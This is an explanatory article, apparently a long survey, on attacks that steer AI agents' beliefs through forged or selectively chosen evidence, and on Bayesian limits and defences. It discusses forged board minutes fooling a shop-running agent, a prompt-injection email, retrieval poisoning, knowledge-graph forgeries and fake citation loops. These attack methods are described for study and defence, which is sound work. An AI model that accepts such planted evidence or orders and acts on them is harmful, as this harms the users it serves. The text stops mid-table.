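# Security of AI systems against adversaries who control their evidence

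## What does it mean to attack an AI through its evidence?

Most of what an AI system treats as true and acts on comes from outside: training text, web pages, the output of other programs, notes it stored earlier, cameras and microphones. Anyone who can change what one of these sources supplies can influence what the system does without breaking into it or giving it an order. Researchers study such attacks under several names, including data poisoning (tampering with training data), sensor spoofing and "attacks by content", which differ mostly in how the false information reaches the system.

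A newsroom snack shop provides a small example of this pattern. In late 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, and the startup Andon Labs let an AI agent called Claudius run a shop at the Wall Street Journal. An agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop to carry out a task. Claudius ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the chat service Slack, while a second agent, Seymour Cash, supervised it as chief executive. Joanna Stern described the episode in a Journal article that To Vima republished. Seymour had just ended an earlier giveaway when the reporter Katherine Long showed Claudius a PDF "proving" that the shop was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the staff. She also provided minutes of a board meeting that never happened. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power of approval and all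 for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who accepted the decision after the two agents discussed it, and everything in the shop became free.

Claudius would have been right to stop charging if its board had voted for that, but it mistakenly accepted the minutes as real. The forgery may not have been the only cause. Anthropic and Andon Labs thought Claudius might have failed because its context window (the text a model can take into account at once) had filled up, and the model had fewer guardrails than the public versions of Claude. Forged documents also don't always work. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a later Andon Labs agent turned down a fake letter on hotel letterhead. But the people testing that agent had also been asking it for firearms and marijuana, so it may have refused more because of what they wanted than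 because it doubted the letter.

### Evidence channels and the arithmetic of belief

An *evidence channel* is any route by which information reaches an AI, including training data, documents the system retrieves while answering, tool outputs, stored memory, and sensors. *Belief steering* means shaping what arrives through these channels so that the AI comes to hold a belief the attacker has chosen. Here, a system believes something if it answers and acts as if it were true. This definition doesn't depend on a theory of machine minds.

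An attacker can shape an AI's evidence without lying. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) divides attacks on evidence into altering the content of documents, poisoning the collection they come from, and manipulating the search that selects among them. An attacker who can push reliable documents far enough down the ranking may not need to write anything false. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) describes an attack in which the planted text is accurate but answers a question slightly different from the user's. The search agent gives that answer to the user's question without checking that the details match.

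Probability theory gives a standard account of how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. The *prior* is the probability a reasoner gives to a hypothesis H before seeing some evidence E, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

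The fraction in the middle, which multiplies the odds, is the *likelihood ratio*. It measures how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

We can work through the board minutes example with invented numbers. Before the PDF arrives, a careful manager thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the board has stopped sales, which is odds of 1 to 99. The board would send minutes like these half the time if it had stopped sales, but they would turn up only one time in a thousand if no vote had taken place. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.001 = 500, which raises the odds to 500 to 99 and the posterior probability to about 83 percent, so the manager stops charging.

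An attacker does not need to interfere with the multiplication. Forging the minutes produces E even though H is false, so one in a thousand is the wrong probability for E when H is false. Claudius was serving a Slack channel of nearly 70 journalists, several of whom were trying to trick it. If forged minutes would turn up there one time in four, the likelihood ratio is only 2 and the posterior stays near 2 percent. Both calculations follow the rule correctly, but they rest on different judgements about who might have written the minutes, and nothing in the minutes settles which judgement is right.

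### False facts and false orders

Prompt injection, the better-known attack on AI agents, places text in an AI's input that the AI treats as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) traces the term to the idea that a third party, neither the user nor the AI, could slip malicious instructions into a conversation. Belief steering uses false information rather than planted instructions.

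*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) compares two imaginary web pages that both sell airline tickets for £100. One tells the visiting agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. The other promises to refund 90 percent of the price after three days. An agent that wants to save its user money should buy from the second page if the promise is honest, but buying there harms the user if the seller is lying. The second page contains no command, so a filter that searches for hidden commands would find nothing there, and true and false claims generally look alike on the surface.

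One can often tell the two apart by asking whether the agent's action would have served its user had the text been true. In the refund case, it would have. The command to ignore competitors is neither true nor false, and no fact would make it worth obeying. By this test, the forged minutes were belief steering, even though they described a decision about who could give orders.

That last case also begins to blur the line, because a false claim about authority can make an illegitimate order look legitimate. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email of this kind, which instructs the reader's AI assistant to extract an employee's details and submit them to an outside system, and claims that the assistant has full authorization to do so. The attack worked half the time in testing with one particular user request. OpenAI argues that the most effective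 real attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories, and that spotting them becomes as hard as "detecting a lie or misinformation".

A single email can contain both planted commands and false evidence, so the distinction between them sorts mechanisms better than it sorts attacks. It is still useful because the two mechanisms need different remedies. If a system could reliably mark which text may issue commands and which is only data, commands planted in the data would no longer work, but false claims in the data could still mislead it. *AgentLSD* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents on security tasks, uses some traps that contain instructions and others that contain only deceptive evidence. *AI Agent Traps*, by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, likewise treats hidden commands and the corruption of an agent's reasoning as separate classes of attack.

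An AI can also be wrong when nobody is attacking it. It may misread a good source, or read an outdated page or a sincere rumour. Schlichtkrull grades false documents by intent, from rumours not designed to fool anyone, to satire, to disinformation, to "botbait", which is disinformation made specifically for AI agents. His example of botbait is a fake marketplace listing that warns human readers away, so that only automated buyers fall for it.

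Only the deliberate kinds count as belief steering, for a practical reason. Accidental errors are mostly untargeted, and a developer can estimate how common they are by testing the system on ordinary documents. An attacker chooses a question where a false answer benefits them, looks for the system's weakest point, and tries something else when a developer fixes it. A low error rate on ordinary documents is therefore weak evidence of how the system will perform under attack.

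### Four questions about the attacker

A threat model describes what an attacker knows and can do. For attacks on evidence, the answers to four questions make up most of it.

1. Which channels can the attacker write to? Writing includes deleting and reordering.
2. What share of each channel does the attacker hold? One hostile page among ten is a different problem from ten out of ten.
3. What does the attacker know about the system? Web agents typically number the buttons and links on a page in order, so an attacker can predict which number an element will get and plant false data to match. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that this made arbitrary clicks possible in three real agents, Anthropic's Claude in Chrome among them.
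4. Can the AI check what it reads against a channel that the attacker does not hold?

Five attackers give very different answers.

| Attacker | Channels | Share | Knowledge of the system | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web author | Retrieved pages | Usually small | General habits of agents | Often available |
| Tool operator | Output of one tool | All of it | The requests the agent sends | Only if another source covers the same matter |
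| Training-data contributor | Training data | Usually tiny | Often not even which model will use the data | Difficult, since the planted belief sits inside the model |
| Sensor spoofer | A camera, microphone or other sensor | Up to all of one sensor, for a while | The type of sensor | A different kind of sensor |
| Distant simulator | None | None | How the AI reasons about its own situation | None of the usual kind |

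The web author is usually the weakest of the five, because on most subjects a single page competes with many others. But a seller may have written nearly everything there is to read about its own product. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) points out that such a seller doesn't need to compromise anyone else's site, because a record it legitimately controls can carry the attack.

*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of the tool operator as attacker, called a "Man-in-the-Tool". The attacker can change what a tool returns but cannot see the agent's internal state, its standing instructions or its weights (the numbers that training sets). The agent can look for inconsistencies and decline to answer, but it has no second source to consult. The lack of a second source is a harsh assumption about the fourth question, and a deployed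 agent with several unrelated tools would be better placed.

Material planted by a training-data contributor may stay in a model for years before anyone exploits it. The sensor spoofer has to be near the target, or at least near what the target is observing. Franklin and colleagues compare the traps that web agents face to tampered road signs in front of a self-driving car. The distant simulator is so far only theoretical. This attacker sends the AI nothing, but gives it reason to think that its observations might come from a simulation the attacker runs.

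### Why a useful agent is an exposed one

Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, a 2025 essay by Barath Raghavan and the security technologist Bruce Schneier, argues against relying on keeping agents away from sources that strangers can write to. OODA stands for observe, orient, decide, act, the cycle that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd used to describe how fighter pilots make decisions. Those pilots could mostly trust their observations, because radar returns have to obey physics and fooling radar took stealth or jamming. Text has no such constraint, and an agent that reads the web observes whatever anyone chose to write there.

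Raghavan and Schneier argue that a later version could not correct this, because people want such agents for their ability to go through far more material than users could ever check. An agent that read only what its owner had already verified would be hard to deceive but would have little to tell the owner. They write that the advantage of reading at web scale "is identical to the attack surface". Zhan and colleagues describe a narrower form of this tension, which they call the "Grounding Paradox". Developers connect models to outside sources to stop them from making things up, but the more a model defers to those sources, the more it depends on them being trustworthy.

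"Identical" is somewhat too strong. Sources differ both in how useful they are and in how many people can write to them, so an agent that skipped anonymous reviews but still read official timetables would lose little useful information and avoid a good deal of risk. Exposure alone also doesn't cause damage. OpenAI's 2026 article observes that an attacker needs a capability to misuse as well as a way in. A fixed cap on refunds, for example, limits the loss however thoroughly someone has misled the agent that grants them. The essay doesn't measure how much usefulness an agent loses by being more cautious, but its central point still holds, which is that strangers can influence an agent that can learn from them.

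### Better reasoning and false premises

Part of the problem should fade as models become more capable. A better reasoner is more likely to notice that a 90 percent refund makes no commercial sense, or that a board which has never met before has suddenly produced minutes. It will also estimate the chance of forgery more realistically. But valid reasoning guarantees true conclusions only when the premises are true. If an attacker can produce the same document whether or not the board voted, and reliably would, then the document is about as probable either way. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the agent can't tell from the document whether the board voted, however intelligent it is. The best it can do is leave its odds unchanged, which means ignoring genuine minutes too.

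The limited evidence available fits this. Schlichtkrull gave 19 models false documents in 60 scripted cases, and the models relayed between 61.7 and 98.3 percent of them. The larger model in a family often did no better than the smaller. He suggests that reasoning and judging trustworthiness are "orthogonal skills", but his results don't fully support this, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did clearly better than the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash. Outside information helped much more consistently than using a larger model. GPT-4.1 relayed 90 percent of the documents unaided, and 45 percent when the experimenter supplied a sentence refuting each one.

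Capability therefore helps most when the agent has other evidence to check and knows that it should check it. Claudius had very little other evidence. Stern writes that the shop had no sensors, door locks or anything else to tell the agent what was happening, and that she logged the stock herself. The people Claudius could most easily have asked about the vote were the journalists in the Slack channel, and the forged minutes named some of them as board members.

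## How far can chosen evidence move a sound reasoner?

The careful manager who believed the forged board minutes applied Bayes' rule correctly but misjudged where the minutes had come from. An attacker can cause that kind of mistake by presenting copies of one report as separate reports, by choosing which true statements the reasoner sees, or by forging evidence.

### Copies that look like confirmations

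Suppose a claim has prior odds of 1 to 99, as with the board minutes, and three reports support it, each with a likelihood ratio of 5. If the reports err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply to 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, which makes the odds 125 to 99 and the posterior 56 percent. If one author wrote all three, the second and third add nothing, because after writing the first, that author would have written the others whether or not the claim was true. The combined ratio is then still 5, and the posterior is 5/104, a little under 5 percent. An attacker can therefore make an unlikely claim seem more likely than not by publishing one weak report under three names, if the reasoner treats the three as independent.

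Chosen evidence can mislead a reasoner even if the reasoner is right about each report. In *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022) studied a receiver who knows exactly how reliable each signal is but wrongly assumes that the signals are independent. They proved that a sender with enough signals can bring this receiver arbitrarily close to any belief, with a probability that approaches 1. In their example, the world is in one of two equally likely states, and the sender wants the receiver to assign a probability of at least two-thirds to the wrong one. The sender succeeds a third of the time with one signal, and two-thirds of the time with ten signals that are each correct 60 percent of the time.

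The sender misleads the receiver by choosing how the signals are correlated. When the state is 1, the sender makes all ten signals read 1 in a third of cases and exactly four read 1 in the rest. Any one signal is then correct with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.6, as the receiver believes. But a receiver who assumes independence takes four 1s and six 0s as favouring state 0 by (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25 to 1, and assigns 69 percent probability to the wrong state. Someone who knew the joint distribution would learn the state with certainty from the same ten signals, since four or ten 1s occur only in state 1. Auditing each source separately would not reveal the problem. Disagreement among sources is not a sign of independence either, since Levy and colleagues show that identical copies can fool the receiver at most half the time and that the sender has to make signals disagree to do better. They describe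 their model as a worst case, because the receiver suspects no correlation at all.

Language models make a cruder version of this mistake. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models on false claims about invented people, so the models had only the supplied news reports to go on. Llama 3.2 accepted 6 percent of the claims after one report and 71 percent after three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4 the figures were 21 and 90 percent. Acceptance fell back with ten copies, so these models weren't multiplying likelihood ratios. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four, accepted none of the claims once a note explained that the copies all came from one wire story. But it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently, and still accepted 36 percent when a note said they were rewrites of one story. The text-matching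 software used in the study to find copies also missed reworded ones. It linked 18.9 percent of 200,000 news articles to a near-copy at another outlet, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded.

The obvious remedy, telling the model to count each source once, is exact only when a source's reports are pure copies. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested this instruction on newer models. Each test case had two sources with three reports each, every report was right 65 percent of the time, and the prompt stated how strongly the reports of one source depended on each other. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth one independent report if they are pure copies, 1.7 if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, and three if it is zero. At zero correlation, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly,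 which made their answers worse because their answers without it had been nearly exact. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies.

Outside an experiment, nobody states in the prompt how correlated the sources are, and their shared origins can be well hidden. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that three AI agents that share a model family, a document collection or a tool may provide much less independent information than their three separate messages appear to.

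### True statements, chosen by someone

Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, give an example of how true statements can mislead. A fifth of the observations equal 9 and the rest equal 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate presents 9s and a rival presents 4s. An audience that sees equal numbers of each calculates an average of 6.5, even though every observation is genuine. If the audience had heard only the first advocate, it would have calculated 9.

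Cao and Sun assume that their audience averages whatever it sees. A sound reasoner would do better by using the correct likelihood, which is the probability that this sender would show this item if the claim were true. That can differ greatly from the probability of the item itself. Suppose a seller shows one favourable trial of a product. A working product passes half its trials and a useless one passes 5 percent, so the trial seems to have a likelihood ratio of 10. But if the seller ran twenty trials and would show a favourable one whenever it had one, a useless product would produce at least one 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰) and a working product almost always would, so the ratio is about 1.6.

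That correction requires knowing about the other nineteen trials, or at least suspecting they exist. Since Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, economists have modelled receivers who treat silence as bad news, because a sender with good news would have shared it. Cao and Sun also cite experiments in which people do this too little. An AI that reads the open web is usually in a worse position than the receivers in these models, because it can't tell how much evidence the seller had to choose from.

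An attacker can succeed by adding very little evidence. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) leaves all the original evidence in place and adds a single true sentence that changes how the evidence seems to bear on the conclusion. When the attack could use the best of ten attempts, it succeeded in an average of 54.9 percent of cases against proprietary models and 80.0 percent against open-weight ones. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) uses many fragments, chosen so that no subset of them logically establishes the attacker's conclusion. Its control condition puts randomly chosen fragments through the same writing process to separate the effect of selection from that of good storytelling.

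### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard answer for a reasoner who knows exactly how the sender picks the evidence. In its example, a prosecutor wants convictions, while a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, and both start with a prior probability of guilt of 0.3. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run, but the law requires an honest report of the outcome, whatever it is.

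A perfectly informative investigation would lead to conviction 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor can double that with an investigation that always reports "guilty" for a guilty defendant and reports "guilty" with probability 3/7 for an innocent one. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones get a "guilty" report. When the judge sees "guilty", the probability of guilt is therefore 30/60 = 0.5, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows that 70 percent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce this result.

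Ignoring the prosecutor wouldn't lower her error rate. She is wrong about 30 innocent defendants when she follows the reports, and she would be wrong about the 30 guilty ones if she acquitted everyone. The prosecutor therefore gets the whole benefit of the investigation.

There is still a limit on what he can do. The judge's belief is 0.5 in 60 percent of cases and 0 in the other 40 percent, which averages to 0.3, her prior. This holds for any investigation whose rule she knows. If s stands for a possible report, then

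Σ P(s) × P(guilty | s) = Σ P(guilty and s) = P(guilty)

with both sums over all possible reports. The prosecutor can choose how her beliefs spread out around the prior, but every report that raises her suspicion has to be offset by others that lower it. It follows that he can bring a belief with prior p up to a level q at most p/q of the time. Here that is 0.3/0.5 = 60 percent, so the investigation above is the best he can do. For a claim with a prior of 1 percent, a sender could get the reasoner to 50 percent belief in at most 2 percent of cases.

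The protection depends on the judge being right about the rule. In the sum, P(s) is the real frequency of each report, but the judge calculates P(guilty | s) from the rule she believes in. If the two come from different rules, the terms no longer add up to the prior. Suppose the prosecutor secretly discards every "innocent" report and tries again until he gets a "guilty" one. The judge still believes the original rule, so she gives every defendant a 0.5 probability of guilt and convicts them all. If she thought the investigation was perfectly informative, she would be certain that each defendant was guilty.

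Kamenica and Gentzkow rule this out by assuming that the sender cannot distort or conceal a result after obtaining it. In a later review, Kamenica (2019) limits the theory to decision makers who understand how the information is generated. Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen drop this assumption in a model described in *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024). Their sender can redact a message after choosing it, and the receiver knows how the sender chooses messages but not how he redacts them. A receiver who mistakes correlated signals for independent ones also misunderstands how the information is generated, which is why the sender in that case can exceed any limit of the p/q kind. A mistaken prior seems less dangerous. Levy and colleagues point to an example by Alonso and Câmara in which the receiver starts from the wrong prior and the sender still cannot achieve full manipulation.

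### One-sided passages in a retrieval system

Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, tested selection on language models that answer using retrieved documents. They used 452 controversial questions, such as whether governments should impose stricter carbon rules, and 4,662 relevant Wikipedia pages. For each question, a language model wrote passages meant to be factually correct but to favour one side, and the experimenters added one, five or ten of them to the collection. A retriever then gave the five most relevant passages to the answering model, which was Llama 3 8B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model or GPT-4.1.

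Wu and Saxena measured stance by converting each passage into a vector and finding the direction along which passages about the same question differed most. A passage's score was its position along that direction, and the scores agreed closely with stance ratings by GPT-5.2 (rank correlation 0.91). The planted passages shifted the retrieved set's scores toward the attacker's stance, and the models' answers shifted the same way. All three models shifted by similar amounts, despite being prompted to think critically about what they read. The effect grew with the number of planted passages and was smaller on datasets whose questions left less room for opinion.

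Fact-checking did not separate the planted passages from the honest ones, so a filter for falsehoods would have found nothing unusual. An automated checker reached no verdict on roughly 70 percent of the sentences in either group. Among the rest, it rated 73 to 79 percent of the planted sentences and 63 percent of the honest ones as supported. These ratings are weaker evidence of truthfulness than the phrase "factually correct" suggests, since the checker marked about a quarter of the decidable planted sentences as false. Wu and Saxena attribute such marks partly to the checker's errors and partly to its reading sentences out of context, and honest Wikipedia text did worse.

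Wu and Saxena also tried three existing methods that rerank passages to get a wider spread of viewpoints. Under these methods, five or ten planted passages still took more than 19 percent of the retrieved places. Two of the three methods also lost between 42 and 65 percent of the relevant honest material that an unattacked system would have found. Wu and Saxena's own defence, BiasDef, looks for a level of relevance above which the passages lean differently from those below it, and drops everything above that level. It let through about as many planted passages as the best of the other methods but kept more honest ones, and it reduced the shift in the answers by a factor of 5.1 to 8.6, depending on the model.

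Even when nobody was attacking, BiasDef reduced the share of relevant pages retrieved, from 0.64 to 0.56. It also relies on the planted passages being both more relevant and more extreme than the honest ones. Wu and Saxena argue that an attacker who moderates the passages to escape the filter also weakens their effect. That is plausible, but an attacker might be content with a small shift across millions of answers. The most relevant pages also sometimes lean the same way because the evidence does, and the filter cannot distinguish this from an attack.

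### Forgery and a cap on trust

An attacker who can forge evidence doesn't need to find suitable true material. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), a single piece of fabricated evidence, refined over three rounds of automated review, raised GPT-5's belief score for false claims to 85.4 percent. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that models are most likely to adopt a wrong answer from outside when they already found that answer plausible, and that they weigh a message differently depending on its claimed source, even when nothing authenticates that source.

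How much should a sound reasoner believe a source that might be forging? There is an exact upper limit. Let E be everything the source has ever said, and let A be the probability that an honest source would say all of it if the claim H were true. Let B be the probability that an honest source would say it if H were false. Suppose that the source is hostile with probability h, whatever the truth about H, and that a hostile source imitates an honest one in a world where H is true. Then

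P(E | H) = (1 − h) × A + h × A = A

P(E | not H) = (1 − h) × B + h × A, which is at least h × A

Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of at most A / (h × A) = 1/h.

With h = 0.1, the source's messages together can multiply the odds by at most 10. A claim that starts at odds of 1 to 99 can't rise above 10 to 99, a probability of about 9.2 percent, however many messages arrive and however detailed they are. The source's good record on other matters doesn't raise the cap if a patient attacker would have built the same record. For this source alone to bring the claim to even odds, h would have to be about 0.01 or lower.

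The drawback is that the reasoner also learns more slowly from honest sources. The table shows a source that sends repeated reports, such as a laboratory that repeats a measurement. If the source is honest, each report has a likelihood ratio of 5, and the reports' errors are independent. The prior odds are again 1 to 99.

| Agreeing reports | Posterior if the source is certainly honest | Likelihood ratio with h = 0.1 | Posterior with h = 0.1 |
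|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 3.6 | 3.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 3 | 56% | 9.3 | 8.6% |
| 5 | 97% | 9.97 | 9.1% |

Five honest reports ought to have settled the question, but the suspicious reasoner has barely changed its belief. A second source helps if the same attacker doesn't control both, since two sources with a cap of 10 each can together multiply the odds by up to 100. But an attacker who can easily create fake identities may well control both, and averaging methods that tolerate some hostile sources work only when few enough of the sources are hostile.

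Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found a related ceiling in police line-ups. They took from earlier experiments that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one about 13 percent of the time. They supposed that 1 percent of line-ups are biased, so that 90 percent of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. From even prior odds, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94 percent with three unanimous witnesses. It falls back towards 50 percent as more witnesses agree, because a long unanimous run is much more likely in a biased line-up than in a fair one with a guilty suspect.

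Accidental bias can be detected because it produces too much agreement. A deliberate forger can avoid this by including as many doubtful witnesses as a fair line-up would have had. The reasoner's belief then stays near the cap instead of falling, and the testimony gives no reason to revise h. The reasoner has to estimate h from other information, such as who could have tampered with the source. A model that takes a document at face value effectively sets h to zero, which removes the cap.

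### Two worlds that look the same

The cap is a special case of a limit on every method of reasoning. Suppose there are two possible worlds: one where the claim is true and the source is honest, and another where the claim is false and an attacker produces the same observations with the same probabilities. The likelihood ratio is 1, as with minutes that would turn up whether or not the board had voted, so a Bayesian who starts out thinking the second world a tenth as likely as the first will still think so after any number of these observations.

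Other methods of reasoning do no better. Any procedure takes observations and returns an answer, perhaps with some randomness. Suppose it answers "true" with probability p in the first world. It receives the same observations in the second world, so it also answers "true" with probability p there. It is therefore wrong with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. These error rates add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds it is wrong half the time or more. If the imitation is imperfect, the total can fall only by as much as the observations differ between the worlds. For example, if no test on the observations can come out positive more than 5 percentage points more often in one world than in the other, the two error rates still add up to at least 0.95.

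The experiment by Metales and colleagues, which used invented people, comes close to this situation. The models had no prior information about these people, received the same kinds of reports for true and false claims, and accepted both at nearly the same rates. A better model could have lowered its confidence in all the claims, but it couldn't have picked out the true ones.

The argument assumes that the attacker controls everything that would distinguish the two worlds. A single observation outside the attacker's control favors one world over the other if its probability differs between them, and enough such observations can establish which world is real. A reasoner with no such observation can still choose an action that does little harm in either world, such as delaying a payment until someone has telephoned the board. Some learning methods guarantee a bound on losses even when an adversary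 picks every observation, but they don't guarantee that the learner's beliefs will be true.

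## How are AI agents misled by what they read while working?

Suppose a software company asks an AI agent whether part of its code is open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form and the program runs them. The agent consults a knowledge graph, a database of things and the links between them. This one lists the functions in the company's code and shows which call which. The agent finds an entry for a function that cleans users' input before it reaches the database, so it reports that the risk is under control. But an attacker added that entry to the graph, and the code contains no such function.

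In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) carried out this attack with only three false entries in a knowledge graph in everyday use, which held about 42 million. Before the attack, the agent found nothing relevant in the graph, so it replied that it couldn't confirm that the code cleaned its input. Afterwards, it traced the false chain of functions and drew the conclusion the graph supported, that the risk "appears to be mitigated".

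The false function passed through several stages on its way to that answer, and each offered a chance to stop it.

| Stage | What happened | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The attacker added entries through a shared login that allowed changes | Give the agent's tools a login that can only read |
| Retrieval | The agent's query matched the false entries | Return each entry with its author and date |
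| Context | The entries reached the model in the same form as real ones | Mark entries that nobody has traced back to the code |
| Reasoning | The model inferred that the code cleaned its input | Search the code itself for the function |
| Action | The agent declared the code safe | Require a separate test before anyone relies on the answer |

Of these, only the read-only login would have kept the entries out of the graph, and it leaves other routes open, such as the process that builds the graph from the code. Anyone can publish on the open web, so checks there have to start at retrieval. Earlier research concentrated on that stage. For example, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time by planting passages in the collection a model searched. Researchers have since looked more closely at what agents do with false material once they have it.

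### What makes an agent doubt a record?

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues gave nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a tool for querying the graph and asked each model 30 times whether the code was safe from SQL injection. One run timed out, and the models accepted the false function in the other 269. For a model that accepted it 30 times out of 30, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 88.4 to 100 percent. Six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers contained caveats, and the raters first classed them as mixed. If those six are not counted as acceptances, the model's rate is 80 percent, with an interval from 61.4 to 92.3 percent. A different forgery, which advertised a fake new version of a software package, succeeded in all 270 runs.

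The forgeries had to be reasonably good. Three of the models never accepted a function with a suspicious name such as "hack_sanitize_v2". They accepted one with a sensible name but a telltale flaw, such as the wrong file extension, in 15 to 32 percent of runs. They always accepted it once the naming was right and the entry mentioned a well-known security standard. They also mostly rejected planted examples of visibly insecure code, accepting them in at most 20 percent of runs, but they did so because they recognised bad code, not because they doubted the graph.

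Changing the question or how the data arrived made a large difference. The table shows results for three models. Each figure is based on about 30 runs, with 95 percent intervals in brackets where Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues report them.

| Test | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted: yes/no question, data from a real tool | 100% (88.4–100) | 100% (88.4–100) | 100% (88.4–100) |
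| Accepted: yes/no question, data pasted in as text | 96.7% (82.8–99.9) | 0% (0–11.6) | 0% (0–11.6) |
| Accepted: open question about security | 3.3% | 6.9% | 55.2% |
| Caught after a specific challenge, real tool | 96.7% (82.8–99.9) | 100% (88.1–100) | 100% (88.4–100) |
| Caught after a specific challenge, pasted text | 100% (88.4–100) | 43.3% (25.5–62.6) | 26.7% (12.3–45.9) |
| "Caught" after a general challenge: false data / genuine data | 100% / 100% | 96.7% / 96.7% | 73.3% / 73.3% |

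When asked the open question, which was to analyse the code's security in general, the models tended to hedge instead of giving a verdict. The low figures for that question therefore don't necessarily mean that the models noticed anything wrong with their data.

Testing an AI agent only with data pasted in as text can make a vulnerable model look safe. GPT-5.1 rejected the false function in all 30 runs when it appeared in the prompt and accepted it in all 30 when a tool returned it. In another experiment, with 160 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6, acceptance dropped only when a tool returned plain text instead of structured data, in one case to 4 runs out of 10. That result doesn't fit the explanation that models simply trust tools more than text.

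Telling a model to be suspicious helped only when the warning was specific. After the model had answered, the experimenters asked either whether any of its data could be unreliable or whether an attacker could have inserted the particular function. The general question made models withdraw their conclusions exactly as often when the data was genuine as when it was false, so a withdrawal did not indicate whether the data was false. Standing instructions to verify every tool's output had no measurable effect.

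The specific question worked very well with real tools, but the defender must already know which record to suspect. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for it, so some of its success may come from the same tendency to back down. They also note that their tool returned the same data whatever the agent asked for, which a model told to reconsider might have treated as suspicious.

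Giving the agents a second source helped more, even though no one pointed out the false record. When the agents could also search the source code and found no such function there, two of the three models never simply accepted the graph in 10 runs each, and the third accepted it in 2 of 8. These samples are small, and 0 out of 10 is still compatible with a true acceptance rate of about 30 percent. The contradiction was also unusually clear. In an earlier test, the function was merely missing from the company's work records, and the agent explained this away by saying that not every code change appears in them.

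### False search results and false trails

The agent in these experiments usually had one source, and the attacker had corrupted the relevant entries. Web searches normally return a mix of reliable and unreliable results. To study that case, Zhan and colleagues, whose tool-operator attacker appeared earlier, built POTEMKIN, a test program that sits between an agent and its tools and alters what the tools return. They used it for more than 11,000 runs on five agents, each limited to ten tool calls per task.

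In one set of experiments, Zhan and colleagues had agents judge whether each of 150 claims was true, using search results in which one, three or five of the ten passages were false. Excluding cases where the agent declined to give a verdict, the share of wrong verdicts rose from 7.9 percent without an attack to 40.2 percent with one false passage. It was 55.8 percent with three false passages and 57.9 percent with five, so an attacker gets most of the effect while most of the results are still genuine.

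Passages in the neutral style of a news agency misled the agents most often, in 54.8 percent of cases, compared with 42.4 percent for formal passages full of citations and 36.9 percent for vague rumours. Zhan and colleagues also report that agents wrongly rejected true claims about twice as often when the wording was cautious ("results suggest") as when it was confident ("results prove"). If so, an attacker could discredit a true claim by making it sound tentative. But the difference is about ten wrong answers against five across all the agents, and almost all of it comes from two models, so the result is suggestive but needs a larger test.

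In the other set of experiments, agents had to survey research on a topic using a database of 9,878 real papers and their references. Zhan and colleagues added fake papers that cited one another in a loop. The attack works if the agent treats the references as real and spends its limited steps following them, even if it believes nothing false about the topic. Agents that entered a loop typically spent between 44 and 73 percent of their retrieval steps on fake papers, and a two-step loop wasted about as much retrieval as a five-step one.

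Only 0.9 percent of runs kept returning to the same fake papers, so the study's abstract overstates the result when it describes agents collapsing into "infinite loops". More often, an agent followed the false references without looping, or looped once and stopped. Some agents also confidently cited the fake papers in their surveys, so the harm went beyond wasted effort.

This table shows how each agent did against both attacks. The bottom five are newer models that Zhan and colleagues tested on at most 100 tasks per attack, so their figures are uncertain by up to ten percentage points either way.

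| Agent | Wrong verdicts, half of passages false | Entered a false trail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 55.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% |
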